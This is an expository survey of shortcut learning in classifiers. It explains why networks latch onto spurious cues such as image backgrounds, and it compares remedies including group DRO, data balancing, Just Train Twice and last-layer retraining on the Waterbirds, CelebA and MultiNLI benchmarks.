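Linear models can also learn a shortcut first, even when the intended feature is perfect and neither feature is simpler in the sense of Shah and colleagues. Suppose that the label is +1 or −1. The intended feature always has the same sign as the label and a size of 1. The shortcut has a size of 3 and the right sign in 95% of the examples, the majority. The classifier multiplies the features by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results and answers with the sign of the total. Multiplying the total by the label gives a score that is positive when the answer is correct:

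majority score = w₁ + 3w₂

minority score = w₁ − 3w₂

When both weights are zero, every example contributes equally to the gradient. The first step therefore has the direction

(1, 3 × (0.95 − 0.05)) = (1, 2.7)

With these weights, a majority example scores 1 + 8.1 = 9.1 and a minority example scores 1 − 8.1 = −7.1. The classifier gets every minority example wrong, although it already gives the intended feature a positive weight. A shorter step would bring the scores closer to zero without changing their signs.

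In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) prove a similar condition for the start of training in an idealised wide network. The network learns the shortcut faster at first if the shortcut's strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the intended feature's strength, where α is the majority's share of the data. In the example, the shortcut's side is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, which exceeds the intended feature's strength of 1.

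As training continues, the majority examples contribute less to the gradient because the classifier already gets them right, and the minority examples contribute more. With unlimited time, gradient descent on data like these approaches the largest-margin solution. Among all weights of the same length, this solution makes the lowest score on any training example as high as possible. The lowest score here is w₁ − 3|w₂|, so any weight on the shortcut reduces it, and training approaches the direction (1, 0), which ignores the shortcut.

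Training takes a very long time to reduce the classifier's reliance on the shortcut. With tiny steps and an exponential loss, which is similar to the usual logistic loss, the shortcut's weight settles at ln(19)/6, or about 0.49. The intended feature's weight, w₁, keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time. The classifier labels the minority examples correctly once w₁ passes about 1.5. After that, halving the shortcut's share of the score requires doubling w₁, which roughly squares the training time.

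Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that, on this kind of dataset, the shortcut's influence declines as 1/ln t, where t is training time. The decline is slower when the correlation is stronger. They call the cause statistical skew because it depends on how many examples support the shortcut.

To test for this skew in neural networks, they made two copies of each training image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until there were ten for every contradicting copy. Duplicates don't change the largest-margin solution because they add no new images, but networks trained on the skewed set still relied more on the cue. This happened with both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

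Failure on minority examples can therefore have two causes. The network may have learned the intended feature but not yet unlearned the shortcut, as in the linear example, or it may never have learned the intended feature, as in the experiments of Shah and colleagues. More training could help in the first case, but improvement is logarithmic in training time and so too slow to be practical.

### Memorising the exceptions

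More training does not help if the largest-margin solution uses the shortcut. This can happen when the inputs contain enough irrelevant detail for the model to memorise the minority examples one by one. Suppose the linear model has 200 training examples, 10 of them in the minority. Each example also has its own extra input, which is 10 for that example and 0 for all others. These inputs contain no information about new examples, but a weight on one of them can correct the model's prediction for a single training example.

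The largest-margin solution also has the smallest sum of squared weights that brings every training score up to at least 1. Using only the intended feature requires a weight of 1, so the sum is 1. A weight of 1/3 on the shortcut also gives the majority examples a score of 1, but adds only 0.11 to the sum. The ten minority examples then score −1. Raising each of them to 1 requires a weight of 0.2 on its own extra input, which adds 0.04 per example and brings the total to 0.51. The best solution combines the two approaches and has a sum of 0.32.

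| Classifier | Weight on intended feature | Weight on shortcut | Score of a new majority example | Score of a new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first step | 1 | 2.7 | 9.1 | −7.1 |
| Largest margin, two features only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest margin, with extra inputs | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.90 | −0.26 |

The last classifier gets all 200 training examples right but would get every new minority example wrong.

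This example has more weights than training examples, but the effect does not depend on that. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input had size 1 and always predicted the label correctly. Another, the shortcut, had size 10 and predicted it correctly 90% of the time. The rest were random noise. The model classified all the training examples correctly. On new data, it was right about 90% of the time where the shortcut held and about 30% where it did not.

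Puli and colleagues prove that the largest-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if exceptions to the shortcut are rare, the shortcut is large and there are enough noise inputs for each exception. Their proof relies on the fact that weights matching one example's random noise raise that example's score in proportion to the number of noise inputs, but change other examples' scores only in proportion to the square root of that number.

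If favoring a large margin causes shortcut learning, a different training objective should reduce it. In the set-up that Puli and colleagues studied, when there are fewer input dimensions than training examples, the intended rule is the only linear rule that gives every training example the same score. They designed losses that encourage equal scores, and these reduced shortcut learning on several vision and language tasks.

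Real images can create a similar incentive without any added noise. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights needed to separate the classes by a fixed margin grow with the number of training images. They did not explain this growth, but it may occur because a larger set includes more hard cases. Fitting only the few images where the shortcut fails therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole training set. A classifier can keep its weights small by using the shortcut for the majority of images and the intended features for the rest. The researchers call this geometric skew.

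### Model size

A larger model has more capacity to memorise exceptions. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the width of a network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Blond men were the smallest group, and the training loss was reweighted to give each group the same total weight. The narrowest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst group. The widest networks fitted the training data perfectly and had a lower average error, but their worst-group error was above 60%.

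Their explanation is close to the arithmetic above, except that the intended feature is noisy. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the minority examples, while a model that uses the intended feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all examples. Solutions with small weights therefore tend to use the shortcut when the minority is small and the shortcut is much less noisy than the intended feature. In simulations, larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were equal in size.

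Reweighting does not help a model that can fit every training example, because the largest-margin solution depends on which examples are in the training set, not on how heavily each is weighted. Deleting majority-group examples changes that solution. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on only 3.4% of the CelebA training data, with groups of equal size, its worst-group error fell to 15.1%.

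The effect of model size in these experiments applies to reweighted training; under plain training, models of every size did badly on the worst group. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) even finds that larger models generally improve or stabilise minority performance in regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) describe one way model size can affect shortcut reliance under plain training. With plenty of data and no penalty on large weights, linear regression learns to rely on the shortcut almost not at all. A moderate penalty usually lowers error on in-distribution (ID) data but makes the model rely on the shortcut. Under certain conditions, the penalty that gives the best ID result is in the range where reliance still rises with the penalty.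 They also prove that a very wide model built on random nonlinear features behaves like a penalised linear regression, even without an explicit penalty. Larger models therefore do not always increase error on minority groups, and the effect depends on the training objective, the balance of groups and the noise in each feature.

### A proof for the XOR task

Many of these proofs cover linear models, or wide networks approximated as having nearly fixed features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) instead analyses a two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard variant that calculates each step from a small batch of examples.

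The intended rule is XOR (exclusive or), where the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ. Neither input alone predicts the label, so no linear rule can solve the task. A third input matches the label in all but a small share λ of examples, and all other inputs are random. Every batch contains new examples, so the network cannot succeed by memorising its training set.

The shortcut wins in three stages:

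1. In a very short first stage, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the unit's effect on the output. The unit then pushes majority examples towards the correct answer.
2. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar proportional rate, but they receive a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about the square root of the number of inputs.
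3. Once the network classifies the majority examples confidently, they contribute little to the gradient. This slows the growth of the shortcut weights and almost stops that of the XOR weights.

As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This holds even after the network has trained on about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

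The proof assumes that the minority's share shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so it covers only extremely strong shortcuts. The researchers also ran simulations with 100 inputs and fixed minority shares. When the share was large enough, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, some units learned XOR while others kept the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Having the two features in separate units could explain why last-layer retraining works. That method adjusts only a network's final layer, and its success shows that the network has often already learned the intended feature.

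### What counts as easy in a photograph?

Researchers choose which feature is easier in the artificial tasks, but have to infer it in photographs. The explanation is circular if their only evidence that a cue is easy is that networks use it. Hermann and colleagues faced this problem with Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Their network relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, so they concluded that the background was more available than the bird. They tested this by making the birds larger, removing patches of background or removing its colour. Each change improved recognition of birds on misleading backgrounds. The experiment identifies properties that make a background easy to use, but does not provide a general scale for comparing a background with a bird.

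Fazla and Hashemi tracked a standard image network, ResNet50, as it trained on Waterbirds. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), they measured its response to whole pictures of landbirds on land, to the birds alone and to the backgrounds alone. The response to the backgrounds settled much sooner than the response to the birds. This fits their theorem, but the theorem could not have predicted from the pictures which feature the network would learn first, because it leaves the strengths of the two features unknown.

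Which features are easy to learn also depends on the network's architecture and starting weights. Location was an easy cue for the fully connected network that sorted stars from moons, but convolutional layers make location harder to use. Hermann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when two features are equally predictive, networks usually favour the one that a linear classifier could extract more easily from the untrained network. Pretraining changes the starting weights, so it can change which feature is easier to learn, but it doesn't necessarily favour the intended one. The effect of background availability on Waterbirds also appeared in models pretrained on ImageNet.

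Bombari and Mondelli propose a measure of simplicity that researchers can calculate before training. By this measure, a background is simple if most of its variation across images lies along a few directions, as when its pixels tend to change together. To test this, they processed the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs to spread the variation more evenly. Reliance on the background fell as their theory predicted, though this result was for regression models, not deep networks.

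Theories that include only one shortcut and one intended feature may also be too simple. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, so the two are hard to separate in trained networks. In the Waterbirds dataset, landbirds outnumber waterbirds, and this imbalance acted as another shortcut. The availability measure could also miss a shortcut if the network learned another one faster.

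Some shortcuts are invisible to people. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs, making most bluish and a few greenish, with no correlation between tint and animal. A ResNet still lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when all the test pictures were greenish. The researchers traced the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

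Groups can also differ in difficulty without any obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that simplicity bias can widen accuracy gaps even between groups of equal size, if one is more complex for the model than another.

The feature a network prefers can change with the amount of training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a more complex rule is worth using only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the rule. A simple shortcut gives the shortest total description when there are few examples, but a complex feature can give a shorter one when there are more, so additional data can move a network from the shortcut to the intended feature. If the unreliable cue is the more complex one, additional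 data can instead move the network towards that cue, and a smaller training set protects against this. Networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark switched features in the order the theory predicted.

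## How do datasets with labelled groups expose shortcuts?

Sagawa and colleagues prepared three datasets for their 2019 work on group shifts: Waterbirds (used in several experiments above), CelebA and MultiNLI. Every example has a label for its spurious attribute. Researchers now use these datasets mainly to compare training methods meant to prevent shortcut learning.

### Three datasets

To make Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs in the CUB dataset and pasted them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have a matching background.

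| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A test set with the same proportions as the training set would contain fewer than 70 waterbirds on land among its 5,794 images, too few to estimate accuracy on that group precisely. The researchers therefore put half of each class on each background in the test set. They calculated average accuracy for the original mixture by weighting the four group accuracies by their shares of the training data. They also balanced the backgrounds in the validation set, the held-out data used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In most projects the validation data would be as skewed as the training data, and they warned that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would then be noisier.

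In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to distinguish blond from dark hair, and the spurious attribute is the person's sex. Nobody constructed this correlation. In the training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, which leaves 1,387 images of blond men out of 162,770. Each background in Waterbirds predicts a different class, but in CelebA most people of both sexes have dark hair. A rule that called every woman blond and every man dark-haired would be right on only 55% of the training images, while always answering "dark" would be right on 85%. Sex therefore helps a network only in combination with other evidence, mainly by making "blond" a less likely answer for a man.

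The natural language inference dataset MultiNLI has six groups, which combine each of three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the hypothesis. Of the training hypotheses that contain a negation word, 76% are contradictions, compared with a third of all hypotheses. But only 7% of hypotheses contain one, so the cue doesn't help on most examples. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

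### Results of plain training

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned standard pretrained networks on each dataset with the usual settings, using ResNet-50 for the pictures and BERT for the sentences.

| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 entailments with negation | 82.5% | 65.7% |

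The networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. They failed only on new examples, which fits the earlier account of networks that memorise exceptions to a shortcut.

Measuring accuracy separately for each group makes the role of the spurious attribute clearer. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports these accuracies for plain training with settings chosen to favour the worst group. On Waterbirds, the network recognised 99.3% of landbirds on land but 73.3% of those on water, and 96.3% of waterbirds on water but 72.6% of those on land. On CelebA, it recognised 89.1% of blond women and 47.2% of blond men. On MultiNLI, a negation word raised accuracy on contradictions from 77.0% to 94.5% and lowered it on neutral pairs from 81.8% to 67.9%, the lowest of any group. Accuracy on the smallest group, entailments with negation, was 80.4%,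 so a model does not always do worst on the rarest group.

A network can have a low worst-group score without having learned the shortcut from its training data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on birds against plain grey, so its training data contained no link between birds and scenery. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds test pictures was 75.2%, about the same as the 73.8% of a network trained on the usual skewed pictures. Unfamiliar scenery alone can evidently cause many errors. It is therefore better to compare the network trained on skewed pictures with one trained on pictures in which birds and backgrounds were unrelated, which scored 91.9%. The 18-point gap between these two networks comes from the correlation, because their training pictures otherwise have the same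 kinds of birds and scenes.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Plain training minimises the average loss, in which 56 waterbirds on land barely count. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over the examples in g

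Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g. Like worst-group accuracy, this objective covers every possible mixture of the groups.

Jumping to the worst group at every step makes training unstable. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues shifts its attention gradually, by giving each group a weight and repeating four steps:

1. Draw a group at random, and then a training example from that group.
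2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 2.0 and 0.2, and η is 0.1. If the losses stay the same while the algorithm draws each group ten times, the weights end up in the ratio e² to e^0.2, or 0.86 to 0.14. In practice, the network improves on the first group, so that group's loss falls and the weights stop diverging. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than plain training for the same number of passes through the data.

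With the usual training settings, group DRO did not help on CelebA and hardly helped on MultiNLI. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups, so minimising the highest group loss is no different from minimising the average. The method worked once the researchers prevented the network from fitting everything, either by making the penalty on large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times stronger than usual or by stopping after a single pass through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets.

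| Setting | Waterbirds, plain | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, plain | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One pass | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same restrictions made plain training worse. A network that cannot fit every training example has to get some wrong, and errors on a rare group add little to the average loss. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, plain training got only 35.7% of its worst training group right, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. On MultiNLI the penalty did not help, but early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

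Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. Under group DRO with the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. The addition is 0.134C for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.017C for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight than its training loss alone would. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

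In a final comparison with a wider search over settings, group DRO beat plain training on the worst group by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was lower by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points, respectively. The method needs a group label for every training example, and the search over settings also needs group labels on the validation set. Group DRO can still help when the labels are imperfect. When the researchers replaced sex with "wearing lipstick" on CelebA and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups, worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for plain training under the same penalty.

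### Balancing the training data

A simpler remedy is to break the correlation in the training data. Subsampling deletes examples at random from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA and 9,126 of 206,175 examples in MultiNLI. Reweighting keeps all the examples but draws those from rare groups more often, so each group appears equally often in training. Both methods need group labels on the training set. Balancing only the classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds, needs no group labels but leaves the link between class and background in place.

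Sagawa and colleagues compared group reweighting with group DRO. Reweighting came within 3.4 points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 5.6 points on CelebA, but its average accuracy was about two points lower than that of plain training. On MultiNLI, both its worst-group and average accuracy were lower than with plain training. They also explained why fixed weights may not be enough. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, some set of fixed weights always leads to the same solution as group DRO. Neural network losses are not convex, and they constructed a small example in which no fixed weights lead to the solution with the lowest worst-case loss.

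Deleting data to balance the groups can work about as well as group DRO. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested 50 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated each combination five times. Group subsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, compared with 87.1% and 86.9% for group DRO. These differences are within the variation between runs. Subsampling took a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data, while group DRO took 39. The study compares methods only by worst-group accuracy, so it does not show how deleting about 95% of the data affects average accuracy.

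Group DRO kept a clear lead on MultiNLI, with 78.0% against 69.6% for group reweighting and 68.9% for group subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because negation words are rare. A network must learn other features to classify the 93% of hypotheses without them, so removing the correlation brings only a small benefit, which the loss of training data cancels out. This conjecture is consistent with the group sizes.

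Subsampling also depended less on regularization. With a weak penalty and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy averaged over datasets fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for group subsampling. The earlier theory of largest-margin solutions predicts this difference.

### Just Train Twice

Labelling the spurious attribute of every training example is expensive, and sometimes nobody has thought of the attribute in advance. Liu and colleagues instead use a network's own mistakes to find the exceptions. Their method, Just Train Twice, works as follows:

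1. Train a network in the plain way, but stop early, before it can memorise the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a new network on all the data, with each example in the error set repeated many times.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data, which implies an error set of only about 260 images. Landbirds on water made up roughly another quarter. About half were waterbirds on water, even though the background predicts the correct label for these images. The first network probably misclassified many of them because waterbirds are the rarer class.

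These images also helped, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group barely changed the result. The method therefore seems to work by roughly rebalancing both groups and classes, and the particular images that the first network found difficult matter little.

Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy above plain training by 14 points on Waterbirds, 34 on CelebA and 5 on MultiNLI, while average accuracy fell by 4.0, 7.6 and 3.8 points. On CelebA, it lost more average accuracy than group DRO and improved worst-group accuracy less. It needs group labels only for the validation set, which is used to tune the length of the first training run and the number of repetitions to the data. On Waterbirds, a first run of 40 to 60 passes worked well, and shorter or longer runs produced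 less useful error sets.

### Labels for choosing a model

The validation set has few group labels, but they strongly affect the results. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Plain training scored higher than this on both datasets when its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy.

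Idrissi and colleagues measured the same effect for seven methods. They averaged the results over the three datasets above and CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments.

| Method | Group labels in training | Average of the four worst-group accuracies | Loss if chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | no | 73.5% | 15.6 points |
| Just Train Twice | no | 74.1% | 19.7 points |
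| Class reweighting | no | 76.2% | 13.1 points |
| Class subsampling | no | 69.6% | 24.4 points |
| Group reweighting | yes | 78.4% | 17.2 points |
| Group subsampling | yes | 78.8% | 10.4 points |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5% | 14.9 points |

Group labels on the training set added about 4 points, the difference between group DRO and class reweighting. Group labels on the validation set added 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. With good settings, plain training reached 85.5% on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 60.0% in the first experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. Just Train Twice reached about the same accuracy, 85.6%. Part of the advantage that papers report for a new method may therefore come from tuning its settings more carefully than those of plain training.

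A small validation set can be enough. Liu and colleagues reduced the Waterbirds validation set to 119 images and the CelebA one to 993 without losing worst-group accuracy. When they used only a twentieth of the Waterbirds set, about 60 images, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%. The Waterbirds results would be less favourable in an ordinary project, because the validation set has balanced backgrounds. A set of 119 images with the proportions of the training data would contain only one or two waterbirds on land.

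### Retraining the last layer

A network that classifies birds by the background may still have learned to recognise the birds themselves. Its earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of them to produce the answer. If some features describe the bird and others the scenery, the last layer's weights alone could cause poor accuracy on unusual backgrounds.

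Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds in the standard way, then showed them the test birds on a grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. Even a network that had seen no birds on mismatched backgrounds in training improved from 38.4% to 94%. They also found that a network's score for a whole picture was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird and for the background, so a misleading background can lead to a wrong answer even when the network recognises the bird well.

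All these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned to recognise birds there. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues, in which a handwritten digit was the shortcut and a second picture determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of the training images, a simple classifier could identify the second picture's class from the network's features almost as accurately as a network trained without the shortcut. When the digit always matched the label, the classifier still worked if the second picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but much less well if it was a photograph of a car or truck. Whether a network learns the intended feature thus depends on how reliably the shortcut predicts the label and how much harder the intended feature is to learn.

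Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, starts with ordinary training on the full dataset. The researchers then freeze every layer except the last and fit a new last layer to a small set of held-out examples in which all groups are equally common. Fitting this layer amounts to logistic regression, so it takes very little computing time.

Deep feature reweighting needs no group labels on the original training data. It uses labelled validation examples both to fit the last layer and to choose settings, so it relies on these labels more than Just Train Twice does. The source of the examples also matters. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted last layers to the same frozen features, using group-balanced examples from either the training set or the validation set. On Waterbirds, where the smallest training group has 56 images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training examples and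 92.5% with validation examples. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, the difference was under two points.

The balanced validation set of Waterbirds probably contains more than 100 waterbirds on land, about twice as many as the training set. Last-layer retraining on the validation set therefore has an advantage over group DRO and balancing, which do not train on these extra examples of the rarest group. A fair comparison would have to train every method on the same examples.

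### Inferring the groups

Several recent methods try to recover the groups from the features of a partly trained network. If the network relies on the background, a waterbird on land should have features that resemble those of a typical landbird. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that, in a simple model with an intended feature of size 1, an exception lies closer to the centre of the wrong class if the square of the shortcut's size times its correlation with the label exceeds 1. In the linear example of the previous section, the shortcut had size 3 and correlation 0.9, so the product is 8.1 and the exceptions would be easy to find. With a weaker shortcut, they would stay close to their own class, but the network would also rely on the shortcut less. On image and text benchmarks, the method based on this idea improved worst-group accuracy by more than 20% over plain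 training.

Wang and colleagues' method, ProME, ranks training examples by a similar measure. After brief plain training, it calculates the average features of each class and measures how much closer each example is to its own class's average than to the other's. It splits the examples at the median of this measure and continues training with a penalty for unequal losses in the two halves. Finally, it uses labelled validation examples to fit a new last layer to each of several saved versions of the network, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. ProME's worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA.

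The inferred groups may contribute little to these scores. Only 5% of the Waterbirds training images have a conflicting background, so even a perfect ranking would leave the lower half with 90% ordinary images. In the paper's own comparisons, four variants of the first stage differed by 12.2 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before the last layer was replaced, but by only 1.25 points afterwards. The variant without the penalty, which doesn't use the inferred halves, scored 90.7% after retraining, compared with 90.3% for the standard variant. Most of the final accuracy on Waterbirds therefore seems to come from plain features and a last layer fitted with group labels.

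*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses no group labels at any stage. Its neural classification tree starts with one output for each class. After a first round of training, it splits each class into an easy branch for the training examples it classified correctly and a hard branch for the rest. The network then learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and can split the branches again. For a new image, the branch with the highest score determines the class. The researchers choose the tree's depth using the lowest validation accuracy among the groups that the tree itself has formed.

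They also calculate how many exceptions an error set should contain. If a share ρ of the examples follows the shortcut, and the early network contradicts the shortcut at a rate of ε, the share of exceptions among its errors is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this share is 72%. In the Waterbirds error set of Just Train Twice, it was actually about 46%, because the first network also made many errors on the rarer class that were unrelated to the background. The tree still separated the groups fairly well. Its hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water, 74% of the waterbirds on land and 73% of the blond men.

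The next table collects the main results. They come from separate studies with different searches over settings, so differences of a few points mean little. Garg and colleagues took the last-layer retraining figures from earlier papers.

| Method | Group labels on the training set | Use of group labels on the validation set | Waterbirds, average / worst | CelebA, average / worst | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
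| Plain training | no | choosing settings | 97.0% / 63.7% | 94.9% / 47.8% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group reweighting | yes | choosing settings | 95.1% / 88.0% | 92.9% / 83.3% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group DRO | yes | choosing settings | 93.5% / 91.4% | 92.9% / 88.9% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group subsampling | yes | choosing settings | – / 89.1% | – / 85.6% | Idrissi and colleagues |
| Just Train Twice | no | choosing settings | 93.3% / 86.7% | 88.0% / 81.1% | Liu and colleagues |
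| Last-layer retraining | no | fitting and choosing settings | 96.7% / 92.1% | 91.1% / 86.9% | Garg and colleagues |
| ProME | no | fitting and choosing settings | – / 93.1% | – / 89.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Classification tree | no | none | 92.8% / 88.0% | 88.4% / 86.1% | Garg and colleagues |

Last-layer retraining loses the least average accuracy on Waterbirds, less than one point, but loses about four points on CelebA. The classification tree loses more on average than most of the other methods, about four points on Waterbirds and over six on CelebA, but it comes within a few points of group DRO on the worst group without anyone having to name the shortcut. So does an earlier method called ExMap, which groups images by heatmaps of the regions that influenced the network. Without group labels, it scored 92.5% on the worst Waterbirds group and 84.4% on the worst CelebA group.

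### SubpopBench and other kinds of shift

Waterbirds and CelebA combine a spurious correlation with unequal class sizes, so a method could improve worst-group accuracy by correcting either. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, built a larger benchmark, SubpopBench, to separate such causes. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Their framework divides the probability of a label y into three factors, where "core" stands for the intended features and a for the attribute:

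P(y | core, a) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the intended features, which should stay the same between training and testing. The second is the evidence from the attribute, and the third is how common the class is. In the Waterbirds training data, a water background multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 19, because 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have one. A model that has learned the training probabilities still applies this factor to the test set, where the correct factor is 1 because the background is uninformative.

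The framework distinguishes four kinds of shift:

- Spurious correlation: the attribute predicts the label in training but not in testing.
- Attribute imbalance: some values of the attribute are much rarer in training than others.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer in training than others.
- Attribute generalisation: some values of the attribute appear only in testing.

One dataset can have several of these at once. Yang and colleagues list spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance for Waterbirds, and spurious correlation and class imbalance for CelebA. For MultiNLI they list only attribute imbalance, since negation words are rare. This supports Idrissi and colleagues' explanation of why balancing gave weak results on that dataset.

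Existing methods improve worst-group accuracy under some kinds of shift but not others. Attribute generalisation, where some groups in the test data have no training examples, is difficult for the remedies above because reweighting cannot help those groups. NICO++, a dataset of objects in various settings, has such empty groups. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) tested methods on it in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, and the best reached a worst-group accuracy of only 37.8%. The method that did best on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++.

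Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose models without group labels. They found that worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst, is surprisingly effective and needs only the ordinary class labels. On CelebA, the group accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for plain training imply an accuracy of about 87% on blond people and 97% on dark-haired people. The lower figure measures accuracy on the class that contains the worst group, while the average of about 96% mostly reflects dark-haired people.

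This criterion is still not very sensitive to shortcuts. Blond men make up only 6% of the blond training images, so if the validation set has similar proportions, a 10-point gain in accuracy on blond men raises accuracy on the blond class by only 0.6 points. The criterion is much more sensitive on Waterbirds, because half of the waterbirds in the validation set are on land. But building that set required knowing the backgrounds, so success on Waterbirds does not show that the criterion would work as well on ordinary validation data.

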